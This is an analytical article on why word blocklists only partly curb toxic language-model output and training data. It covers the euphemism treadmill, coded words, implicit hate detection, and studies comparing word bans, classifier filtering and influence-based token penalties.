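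The prompt asked for a description from which someone could guess the word. The experiment therefore shows that models have some ability to convey a meaning without its usual words, but it provides little evidence of how often they would do so without being asked. It is comparable to a user asking for an insult that contains none of the listed words. The GPT-3.5 refusal and the ban on "Wait" are better evidence for a model that merely tends to be rude, because the prompt in those cases gave the model no reason to replace the missing words.

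### The euphemism treadmill

People have long replaced words they can't or don't want to use. *When Does Language Transfer Help?* (2025) defines a euphemism as a milder substitute for a word that might seem harsh, impolite or taboo. An example is "passed on" for "died". The paper also notes that native speakers may disagree about whether a given phrase is a euphemism.

A milder replacement often doesn't stay mild. "Idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" were once terms in a medical classification of intelligence, according to Cambridge University Press' *Ableist language and the euphemism treadmill* (2020). "Moron" was the newest and replaced "simpleton" and "feebleminded". Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves* traces the same process in the name of an American organisation. The name originally contained "idiotic and feebleminded", which people then considered compassionate.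 Those words became schoolyard taunts, and by 1933 the organisation had dropped them. After further changes, it became the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities in 2007.

People invent a polite word for something they find distasteful, the word picks up the associations of the thing, and they need another. Pinker (1994) called this the euphemism treadmill in *The Game of the Name*, a New York Times essay. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", then "bathroom", then "rest room". Pinker argues that "concepts, not words, are in charge", so a new name takes on the concept's associations and doesn't improve how people see the concept. Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* credits Sharon Henderson Taylor with describing a "euphemism cycle" earlier, in 1974.

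The linguist John McWhorter, quoted in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the euphemism treadmill*, considers the treadmill inevitable and healthy, since opinions change more slowly than words and eventually catch up with each new term. Pinker says that people should be able to choose what others call them, and expects names for minorities to stop changing once equality is achieved. The treadmill therefore doesn't show that changing words is pointless, but both accounts attribute the offence to attitudes that a new word leaves largely unchanged.

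The comparison with a language model holds only in part, because a model's parameters don't change while it writes. "Oaf" doesn't become harsher when the model uses it instead of "idiot". It works as an insult immediately because people already used it as one in the training text. The treadmill affects the list of banned words more, because the list stays the same while usage changes. Polite words turn into insults that the list doesn't contain, and models trained on newer text learn them. Old entries can also lose their force. Pinker doubts that Americans still connect expressions such as "Dutch uncle" with the Dutch, although the Los Angeles Times had put "Dutch treat" on its list of words to avoid.

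### Coded words on social media

Users of moderated platforms can substitute words quickly and deliberately. *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023) studies TikTok creators who change or invent words so that the platform's moderation algorithm won't restrict their videos. This practice is known as algospeak, and one example is "seggs" for "sex" (*Algospeak as Register-Potential*, 2026).

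Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and attached warnings to others. *Thyghgapp*, a study by Georgia Tech researchers, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat* reports that the 17 moderated tags had almost 40 variants each on average. Posts with the variants received 15% more comments and 30% more likes than posts with the original tags.

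Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) claims in its full headline that banning makes things worse, and reports that posts with variant tags discussed self-harm more often than posts from the wider community. But the researchers did not attribute the extra engagement to Instagram's policy. The most committed users may simply have been the most likely to adopt new tags. The study is stronger evidence that the ban failed to end the conversation than that it intensified it.

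These users knew about the restrictions and wanted to get round them. A model under a token ban has no information about the ban unless someone puts it in the prompt, and it can only produce wordings that already have a reasonable probability under the model. It is therefore likely to produce ordinary synonyms much more often than new codes. It may still reproduce codes that people invented if they occur in its training data.

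People also use coded words without any hostile purpose. The University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) reports that users from all backgrounds altered their language on TikTok, and that those most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. Adding every coded word to a blocklist would also remove many of their posts.

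### Detecting what isn't on the list

If lists can't keep up, a moderator needs a way to recognise a meaning in new words. Searching for known euphemisms isn't enough, because the same words are often used literally. "They let him go" may mean that a man was fired or that a prisoner was released. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) gave GPT-4o a sentence in English or Turkish and one expression from it, and asked whether the expression was euphemistic or literal. This method handles the ambiguity, but someone must first pick out the expression.

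*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested models without that help. Two trained annotators read 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and marked every indirect or coded expression. About 45% of the posts contained at least one, but this share was high because the researchers had deliberately included many likely candidates. The researchers then asked three language models which posts contained coded language, with and without a description of eleven ways people disguise a meaning.

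| Method | Correct without the description | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

An older method, which measures how similar the words in a post are to a list of known coded terms, was right in 51.5% of cases, less than the 55% it would have scored by answering "no" every time. Two conventional classifiers trained on labelled posts reached about 68% when the test posts came from different keywords than the training posts. Systems that can use context did clearly better in this comparison, and knowledge of old terms carried over poorly to new ones.

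Even with the description, GPT-5.4 located only 62% of the individual coded expressions, and about 29% of the expressions it marked were false alarms. It recognised 94% of the posts with altered spellings but only 76% of those that used descriptive phrases or hints, which are closest to ordinary paraphrase. On 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, GPT-5.4 was right 70% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 81% of the time. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend using such detectors for a first screening and not for automatic removal, partly because a disguised meaning may be harmless.

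### Counting words and judging meaning

The measured success of a ban depends on what one counts, because substitutes are hard to detect. In an invented example, a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 120 insult the user, 90 of them with a word on the blocklist. Its operator bans the listed words and collects another 1,000 replies to the same requests. None contains a listed word, but 70 still insult the user.

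| Measure | Before the ban | After the ban | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a listed word | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| Replies that insult the user | 120 | 70 | 42% |

The ban succeeded completely by word count, but so would any working string ban, whatever the model wrote instead, because the same blocklist is used to ban the words and to count them. If the 30 insults without listed words stayed as they were, the other 40 are replacements, so the model reworded nearly half of the 90 blocked insults.

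The Taboo experiment is a real example of the same gap. Without a ban, 64% of Gemma's descriptions used a forbidden word or a related form, and masking in advance reduced this to zero. Candussio and colleagues also had Gemma guess the targets from its own descriptions. The beginning of the right word was among its ten most likely answers for 24.7% of the cards without a ban and 17.5% with one. The ban removed all the forbidden words but, by this measure, only about 30% of the successful communication. This proportion is approximate because Gemma is weak at guessing.

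Automatic toxicity scores are biased towards crude words, so they usually fall somewhere between a word count and a judgement by meaning. Suppose a classifier in the invented example detects 95% of insults that use listed words and 60% of the rest, with no false alarms. It would find about 104 insults before the ban and 42 after it, so the measured reduction would be 59% when the true figure is 42%.

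In a fairer test, people would judge a random sample of replies from before and after the ban without knowing which were which. The sample would need to be large, because even with 1,000 independent replies on each side and perfect judges, the 42% in the example would have an uncertainty range of about 23% to 56%. Rating how hurtful each reply is would also capture differences that a yes-or-no judgement misses. For example, a ban that turns "idiot" into "oaf" leaves the number of insults unchanged but may make them milder.

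Human judges have to read whole replies for this, because a reply can be insulting even if no single word in it is.

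## Offensive sentences made of harmless words

"You are not clever" is an insult, though nobody would put any of its words on a blocklist. Schick and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model can easily write biased text using only words that are harmless by themselves, and that many of these words are too important in English to ban. One of the models behind their examples was T5, which Google had trained on web pages that contained no words from a blocklist.

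One example is enough to show that harmless words can form an offensive sentence. It takes more work to find out whether a better list of banned words could catch such sentences, and how much of a model's hostile output they make up.

### Four sentences

Four short sentences show the limits of filtering by words.

| Sentence | Contains "not" | Contains "stupid" | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are clever | no | no | no |
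| You are not clever | yes | no | yes |
| You are stupid | no | yes | yes |
| You are not stupid | yes | yes | no |

(The last sentence is harmless if, say, someone has just called themselves stupid.)

A blocklist blocks any sentence that contains at least one listed word. To block "You are not clever", the list must include "you", "are", "not" or "clever". Listing "not" would also block "You are not stupid", and listing any of the other three would block "You are clever". Any list that blocks "You are stupid" also blocks "You are not stupid", which contains the same three words. So every blocklist either lets an insult through or blocks a harmless sentence. The list with the fewest errors contains "not" and "stupid". It gets three of the four sentences right, but it blocks every English sentence that contains "not".

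A more flexible filter could give each word a weight, add up the weights in a sentence and block the sentence if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. Let $b$ be the combined weight of "you" and "are", and let $c$, $s$ and $n$ be the weights of "clever", "stupid" and "not". The filter has to satisfy four conditions:

$$b+c \le t, \qquad b+n+c > t, \qquad b+s > t, \qquad b+n+s \le t.$$

The first two require $n>0$, since adding "not" must raise the total, and the last two require $n<0$. No value of $n$ satisfies both, so no choice of weights works, regardless of the amount of training data.

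Weighting words still works better than a blocklist. If "stupid" has a weight of 1, "not" has −1 and the threshold is 0.5, the filter blocks "You are stupid" and allows the other three sentences. It misses one insult but blocks nothing harmless, whereas any blocklist that catches either insult also blocks a harmless sentence.

The pattern in the table is an exclusive-or, meaning that a sentence is an insult if it contains exactly one of "not" and "stupid". A fixed weight for "not" can't express this, because the word's effect depends on the word that follows. A language model doesn't have this limitation, because its logits depend on the whole preceding text. It can therefore produce combinations that a word filter can't distinguish.

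Negation also causes trouble for real moderation systems. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines 29 tests for hate speech detectors, based on interviews with people from civil society groups and a review of earlier research. Some of the test sentences share words with hateful ones but are clearly not hateful, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to object to it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a version in ten languages, calls these sentences contrastive non-hate. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective did better on the original tests than the research models did, but still had serious problems with negation and with replies that quote hate to object to it.

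### Listing phrases instead

Banning phrases instead of words has the same problem, and there are many more phrases than words. A list with "not clever" and "you are stupid" sorts all four sentences correctly, but it misses "You are not very clever" and "You are hardly clever", and it blocks "Nobody thinks you are stupid".

Suppose that a hostile remark combines a group, a predicate and a sentence form. With accountants as the group and "dull" as the predicate, the forms include "Accountants are dull", "Why are accountants always so dull?" and "I've never met an accountant who wasn't dull". With $G$ groups, $P$ predicates and $F$ forms, the number of phrases is

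$$G \times P \times F.$$

Fifty groups, 200 predicates and 20 sentence forms make 200,000 phrases. One more group adds 4,000 phrases, and one more sentence form adds 10,000. If each phrase can also include one of ten adverbs, such as "frankly", or none, the total is 2.2 million. The string ban that Paech and colleagues built already ran about 25 times slower with 8,000 patterns.

A programmer could cover all 200,000 phrases with only 50 + 200 + 20 = 270 entries by using a pattern with slots for the group and the predicate. But someone would still have to decide which combinations are hostile. "Accountants are slow" may be an insult or a remark about the week before a tax deadline. Checking every phrase would take about 556 hours at ten seconds each. The pattern would also match "It's unfair to say that accountants are dull", and it would miss any predicate that nobody had thought of.

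Phrase lists work well when the wording is fixed. "Not the sharpest tool in the box" contains no rude word, but people rarely change it and hardly ever mean it literally, so a single entry catches most uses. Slogans and stock threats are similar. A phrase list can also be enough for a program with a small range of possible replies, because its operator can check them all. In open conversation, phrase lists have the same drawback as word lists, because many phrases, like "tied up" on Shutterstock's list, are usually innocent.

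### Output bans on GPT-2

The measurements of output bans on toxic text come from older models with no training in polite conversation, so they are best read as historical evidence. Gehman and colleagues tried several methods on GPT-2 in 2020. The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The last column gives the same probability for 25 texts generated without a prompt.

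| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Word ban | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| One weight per token | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| More training on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The word ban used Shutterstock's list. The next method raised or lowered each token's logit by an amount learned from toxic and non-toxic web pages, using the same adjustments in every context. This is close to the filter that adds up weights, and it did about as well as the ban. More training on non-toxic text, which changes the model's parameters, helped much more.

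This strict measure makes moderate improvements look small. If every prompt carried the same risk and the continuations were independent, a drop from 0.88 to 0.81 would mean that the share of single continuations that were toxic fell from 8.1% to 6.4%, or by about a fifth. For non-toxic prompts, the share would fall from 2.6% to 2.2%, or by about a seventh. These conversions are rough because prompts differ a great deal in risk, and the true shares are probably higher. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) generated one continuation per prompt with GPT-2, and about 4.2% of those from non-toxic prompts were toxic.

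### Why threats survived

Schick and colleagues also generated one continuation per prompt, and they scored six kinds of unwanted text separately. They used GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and banned 403 words from the same list. They chose 1,225 especially difficult prompts, which had led all five models in the 2020 study to write highly toxic text.

| Type of text | No ban | Word ban | Relative fall |
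|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 61.1% | 44.5% | 27% |
| Severe toxicity | 51.1% | 31.5% | 38% |
| Sexually explicit | 36.1% | 22.8% | 37% |
| Profanity | 53.5% | 34.8% | 35% |
| Identity attack | 18.2% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Threat | 16.2% | 15.4% | 5% |

The ban removed about a third of the profanity but almost none of the threats. The difference of 0.8 percentage points for threats is about ten prompts, which could easily be chance.

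The likely reason is that threats consist of ordinary words. All six words in the paper's example, "I'm going to hunt you down!", have everyday uses. Shutterstock's list consists mainly of rude terms, which a threat doesn't need. Adding more violent words to the list would soon affect harmless sentences too. As Surana and colleagues point out, a ban on "kill" also affects a sentence about killing cancer cells.

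Schick and colleagues' own method reduced threats in the same experiment, which counts against the possibility that the prompts made threats almost unavoidable. The method lowers the probability of words that fit a description such as "a threat" in the given context. At its mildest setting, it reduced threats by 30% and profanity by 27%. Harmless continuations were therefore available, but the word list failed to steer the model towards them.

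The profanity that remained is more surprising, since the list is meant to block swearwords. Some swearwords probably aren't on it, and others may have got through in a different spelling. Some of the rest may be false alarms, because Perspective found profanity more often than human readers did.

*Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (Kumar, Ma and Zeligson, 2023) applied the description method to GPT2-XL and added insults to its targets. The average profanity score fell by 47%, but the average insult score fell by only 27%. The researchers found that the method mostly acted like a word ban, although it isn't one. It made certain "trigger words" much rarer but often left the meaning unchanged. In one case, GPT2-XL continued an insulting question to a feminist with a swearword. With the method on, the continuation had no swearing and a much lower insult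 score, but the researchers still judged it offensive. In an example about political bias, "Trump" became "the president" and the bias score rose.

### A larger effect on Llama-2

A later experiment gives a much better result for word bans. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B, a Meta model, on the same 1,225 difficult prompts. They combined a ban on the 403 words with SASA, a method that makes a token less likely if it would move the model's internal state towards states typical of toxic comments. The toxic rate is the same measure as the toxicity probability.

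| Method | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 5.3 |
| Weak SASA | 0.94 | 5.7 |
| Weak SASA and word ban | 0.50 | 14.2 |
| Strong SASA | 0.45 | 7.2 |
| Strong SASA and word ban | 0.08 | 19.7 |

Weak SASA by itself did very little, so the ban caused almost all of the fall from 0.94 to 0.50. By the same rough conversion as before, the share of toxic continuations fell from about 11% to under 3%. This large effect contradicts any general claim that word bans hardly reduce measured toxicity.

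The ban also raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model (here the much larger Llama-2-70B), from 5.7 to 14.2. A perplexity of 5.7 means that predicting each token was about as hard as choosing among 5.7 equally likely options. The rise to 14.2 means that each token was, on average, about 2.5 times less probable. Some increase is unavoidable, because the most predictable continuation of a prompt full of swearing is more swearing. But strong SASA without the ban reached a slightly lower toxic rate than weak SASA with it, at half the perplexity. The ban therefore seems an inefficient way to reach that level, although only strong SASA with the ban brought the rate down to 0.08.

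It isn't clear why the ban did so much more here than in the GPT-2 experiments. Swearing dominated the unrestricted Llama-2's scores, with a probability of 0.93 for profanity, compared with 0.31 for threats and 0.25 for identity attacks. That should help a list of swearwords, but Schick and colleagues used the same prompts and measured a smaller effect. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap, because they scored only one continuation per prompt and Jigsaw had retrained Perspective by the time of the later study. The ban may also have blocked pieces of words that harmless words share, which would have reduced toxicity but made the text less natural. The comparison would have been easier if Ko and colleagues had tested the ban without SASA.

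### Hate without slurs

All these figures rely on Perspective to recognise toxic text, including text without any listed words. Several datasets show how well such systems do this.

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of tweets from the accounts of American extremist groups. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), which uses the dataset, 6,346 of its 22,056 tweets are implicitly hateful, and each of these comes with a plain statement of what it implies. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which also tests its methods on these tweets, reports that implicit hate remains far harder to detect than explicit hate.

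*ToxiGen* (2022) is a larger dataset, with more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups. A language model wrote them, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences for each group. The researchers used some existing classifiers during generation to steer the model toward sentences that those classifiers got wrong. In a sample check, people mistook 90.5% of the machine-written sentences for human writing.

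In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent sentences from ToxiGen and other collections to five commercial moderation services. Among these collections, Civil Comments consists mainly of explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus contains human-written implicit hate and stereotypes. The table shows the percentage of hateful texts each service missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | Social Bias Inference Corpus | ToxiGen |
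|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 25.1% | 51.9% |
| Google | 1.8% | 22.4% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 42.0% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 53.4% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate. OpenAI's miss rate of 33.2% is probably too low, because it doesn't fit the 70.3% accuracy the researchers report for the same test. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, that accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%.

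Google's service missed little because it flagged so much. It marked 58% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments as hateful. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on group names, such as "black", as signs of hate. These names are harmless but often occur in hateful sentences, so a system that gives them a fixed weight makes the kind of error that the four sentences illustrate and flags people who are merely talking about themselves.

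Hostility can also be spread over several sentences. "Good neighbours keep the street tidy. The accountants at number 12 never do" leaves readers to conclude that the accountants are bad neighbours. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) studied arguments of this form directed at real groups. They took 4,745 hateful posts from earlier collections and used a language model to rewrite each as a reasonable-sounding argument. The new text appealed to a shared value and made a claim about the group, but left the hostile conclusion unstated. Two further versions referred to the group only indirectly or hid the hostility behind disclaimers. The researchers then tested 12 systems. The table shows the percentage of texts that the systems recognised as hateful.

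| Systems | Original post | Argument | Group unnamed | Hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conventional classifiers | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

Some of the missed texts may not be hateful. In a sample of 500 cases, human annotators could infer a hostile position from 85% of the plain arguments, 76% of the versions with the group unnamed and only 64% of the most disguised ones. GPT5-mini's 70.4% on the plain arguments is therefore not far below what people would achieve, while the conventional classifiers are far below it. The test contained only hateful texts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The language models tested were small or are now outdated, and the strongest current ones may do better.

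To find out why the systems failed, Su and colleagues gave some models the text along with its unstated intermediate step, such as the claim that the group harms the community. On the most disguised texts, this raised the score of a small Qwen model from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that the models can recognise hostility but don't reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. However, the added step is close to an open accusation, so it also made the test much easier.

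### How far the classifier flatters a ban

A toxicity score could fall sharply after a ban even if the model stayed just as hostile. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, missed 20.9% of the hate in Civil Comments and 75.4% in ToxiGen. Suppose a model writes 100 explicitly hostile texts, and a ban turns each one into a hostile text without listed words. At those error rates, Perspective would detect 79 of the texts before the ban and 25 after it, a measured reduction of 69%.

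This is close to a worst case, because many of ToxiGen's sentences were designed to fool classifiers, and an ordinary substitute such as "oaf" is much easier to spot. The cut-off of 0.5 is also part of the problem. Given a random hateful sentence and a random harmless one from ToxiGen, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, so a lower cut-off would catch more of the hateful sentences but also cause more false alarms.

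A classifier's false positives can also make a ban look more effective than it is. If the classifier counts friendly swearing as toxic, a ban on swearwords lowers the toxicity score without preventing any hostility. Schick and colleagues had people judge continuations of 100 of the difficult prompts. Perspective rated 69% of GPT2-XL's unrestricted continuations as toxic, while the judges rated 39% as toxic.

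The same check also gives some reason to trust Perspective. With the description method at full strength, Perspective's figure fell from 69% to 31%, a reduction of 55%, while the human figure fell from 39% to 20%, a reduction of 49%. Perspective greatly overstated the toxicity but only slightly overstated the improvement. It would probably overstate the improvement from a word ban by more, because a ban removes the cues Perspective relies on. Schick and colleagues had people judge only their own method, so the size of the difference is unknown.

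A good safety score can mean little when the hostility is implicit. Surana and colleagues recently tested DExperts, which steers GPT-2 by comparing the predictions of a model trained on toxic comments with those of one trained on non-toxic comments. Perspective rated every continuation as safe on ordinary prompts and 98.5% as safe on prompts from ToxiGen. The remaining 1.5% is barely above Perspective's error rate on harmless text. In the 2024 audit, it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ToxiGen sentences and missed three quarters of the hateful ones. The steered model may therefore have almost stopped writing hateful text, or it may still have written some in words that Perspective didn't flag.

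## Removing documents that contain listed words from training data

Filtering the training data, unlike banning words in the output, happens before a model has learned to insult people. But a word list can prevent the model from learning this only if most hostile text contains listed words.

### What a page filter removes

C4's filtering rule removes every page that contains an entry from Shutterstock's list, including any unlisted insults on that page, but keeps hostile pages that contain no listed word. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) point out this gap in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* and add that word lists also remove harmless pages that use a listed word in an academic or explanatory context.

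Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that about 0.6% of the pages in C4 have a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or more. That would be about 2.2 million pages, all of which had passed the word list. Some are surely false alarms, and Perspective will have missed other pages whose hostility is less obvious.

The filter is also hard on long pages. If each word has a chance $r$ of being on the list, independently of the others, a page of $n$ words contains at least one listed word with probability

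$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If one word in 10,000 is on the list, the filter drops 3% of 300-word pages but 26% of 3,000-word pages. It can therefore remove a much larger share of the text than of the pages. Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed about 8% of C4's pages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same list removed 21% of the data in an unfiltered version of C4, and page length may explain part of the difference. The list removed 29% of the Pile, another large collection, whose documents are on average 2.4 times as long as C4's.

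### GPT-2 and a model trained on C4

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and tested it on RealToxicityPrompts. They also trained versions on subsets of C4 that excluded every page Perspective scored above a threshold. The table shows the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Training data | Pages kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
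|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's own | – | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| C4 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| C4, scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| C4, scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| C4, scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The model trained on C4 was about as toxic as GPT-2 when given a prompt, but only about half as likely to write something toxic without one. Training on fewer toxic pages may make a model less likely to produce abuse unprompted, but abuse is still the likely continuation of an abusive prompt.

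This comparison shows little about the word list's effect, however, since the first two rows might look the same whether the list had a large effect or none. The two models differ in design and in the kind of web pages they were trained on, and 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic by Perspective's standard. Welbl and colleagues also copied GPT-2's figures from the 2020 study instead of generating and scoring new text.

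The other rows are more informative because they describe the same kind of model. The classifier removed pages that had already passed the word list, and toxicity fell substantially, so the list had missed much of the text from which the model learned toxicity. The filtering and the scoring both used Perspective, which favours the filter, but human judges also found less toxicity. On prompts taken from tweets, the strictest filter reduced the average human toxicity rating from about 0.10 to between 0.02 and 0.04, on a scale where 1 means every judge called the text toxic.

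The strictest filter removed 78% of the pages. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Filtering the output with a separate classifier worked better and didn't require a new model. The program generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one classified as safe. If none passed, it kept the least toxic one. With this method, the unfiltered C4 model scored 0.31 on toxic prompts and 0.05 on non-toxic ones. Adding the strictest data filter lowered these scores to 0.08 and 0.01.

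### The word list by itself

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 without its word filter, on C4 with the filter, and on versions filtered by Perspective at several thresholds. They did the same with the Pile. The columns for toxic and non-toxic prompts give the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25. The last column gives the average percentage of toxic continuations for prompts that mention gender, race or religion.

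| Training data | Data kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, no filter | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 3.9 |
| C4, word list | 78.6% | 74.7 | 31.8 | 2.3 |
| C4, classifier at 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2 | 30.0 | 1.8 |
| C4, classifier at 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| Pile, no filter | 100% | 88.9 | 44.4 | 4.6 |
| Pile, word list | 70.7% | 76.1 | 33.6 | 2.5 |
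| Pile, classifier at 0.5 | 80.7% | 83.3 | 35.0 | 2.2 |
| Pile, classifier at 0.3 | 60.1% | 78.5 | 31.4 | 2.2 |

Filtering training data with the word list reduces toxic output to some extent. On C4, it cut toxic continuations of identity prompts by about 40%. If all prompts carried the same risk, the drop from 84.6% to 74.7% on toxic prompts would mean that about a quarter fewer individual continuations were toxic, and the reduction on non-toxic prompts would be slightly larger. By the same rough conversion, banning the listed words from GPT-2's output prevented a fifth of toxic continuations on toxic prompts and a seventh on non-toxic prompts. The models differ, but removing whole pages should work somewhat better because it also removes the unlisted insults on those pages.

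The classifier's advantage over the word list depends on the data. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed slightly more of C4 than the list did and gave a clearly better result on toxic prompts. On the Pile, the list beat both classifier settings on toxic prompts, even the one that removed more data. Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference of two or three points may be chance, but the results don't support the idea that a word list is always worse.

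Classifier thresholds also aren't comparable across studies. Longpre and colleagues removed a quarter of C4 at a threshold of 0.5, while Welbl and colleagues removed only 15% at the much stricter 0.2. Welbl and colleagues started with a version of C4 that had already been filtered with the word list, which may explain some of the difference.

Other filters can undo part of the benefit. Most builders also remove pages that look badly written, and Longpre and colleagues found that this made their models 7% to 11% more toxic on a combined score. They suggest this may be because a quality classifier rates the Pile's books highly, even though they contain more profanity and sexual content than any other part of the collection.

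### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

A page filter treats every sentence on a page alike. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to find the individual tokens in the training data that make a model toxic, whatever words they belong to. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more.

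In training, each token produces a correction to the model's parameters. If that correction also makes toxic continuations more likely, the token contributes to toxicity. Let $g_{\text{token}}$ be the slope of the model's error on the token with respect to every parameter, and let $g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $g_{\text{harmless}}$ be the average slopes on a set of toxic and harmless continuations. The token's score is

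$$s = (g_{\text{toxic}} - g_{\text{harmless}})^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{token}},$$

where $H$ describes how the slopes themselves change as the parameters change. Subtracting the harmless continuations matters because full stops and words like "the" would otherwise score highly, since they help with any text at all.

Coalson and colleagues then proceeded as follows.

1. They marked the 1% of tokens with the highest scores.
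2. They ranked documents by how many marked tokens each contained and how high the scores were.
3. Working down this ranking, they selected each marked token and its neighbour on either side, until they had 2% of all tokens.
4. They trained a new model that learned to predict the other tokens as usual and to avoid predicting the selected ones.

If $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $p_j$ the probability that the model gives to token $j$ in its context, training minimises

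$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j,$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The second term has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of a selected token in the place where it occurred. The same token remains available elsewhere.

For comparison, the researchers trained some models on text without any page that contained a word from Shutterstock's list, and others on text without any page that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored above 0.25. They replaced the removed pages with clean text so that every model was trained on the same amount, four passes over one billion tokens of web pages. The table shows the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, across toxic and non-toxic prompts combined.

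| Model | No filter | Word list | Classifier | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.560 | 0.390 | 0.304 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.575 | 0.424 | 0.334 | 0.085 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.591 | 0.448 | 0.357 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.593 | 0.422 | 0.350 | 0.085 |

For all four models, the word list reduced the figure, the classifier reduced it further, and the penalty reduced it most, by a factor of seven to ten. The word-filtered Pythia-1B still wrote something toxic after 45% of the prompts, although its training text contained no page with a listed word. It did so after 64% of the toxic prompts, which often contain listed words that a model can repeat. But it also produced toxic text after 26% of the non-toxic prompts, compared with 34% without a filter.

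The scores above come from Detoxify, which learned mostly from explicit abuse. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored the same continuations with a second classifier, trained on the ToxiGen sentences to detect implicit hostility. The next table gives the second classifier's results for Pythia-1B, along with two measures of how well the model handles harmless text.

| Training | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
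|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.563 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 0.455 | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Classifier | 0.410 | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| Influence penalty | 0.230 | 22.2 | 46.4% |

By the rough conversion used earlier, the word list prevented about a third of the continuations that Detoxify labels toxic and about a quarter of those that the second classifier labels toxic. The list therefore seems to have somewhat reduced hostility that contains no rude words. The true reduction may be smaller, because a classifier trained on implicit hostility probably also scores swearing as hostile, and some of the measured fall could be less swearing. On AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, the list lowered implicit toxicity only from 0.581 to 0.514, while the penalty lowered it to 0.306.

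Finding the right tokens accounts for part of the penalty's success. When the researchers trained Pythia-410M to ignore the selected tokens, without penalising them, it scored 0.26, still better than the classifier's 0.33. With the penalty, it scored about 0.09. The size of the selected pieces of text also matters. In an earlier experiment on the smallest model, the researchers selected whole stretches of training text with the highest influence, and removing a tenth of the data this way reduced toxicity by no more than 10%.

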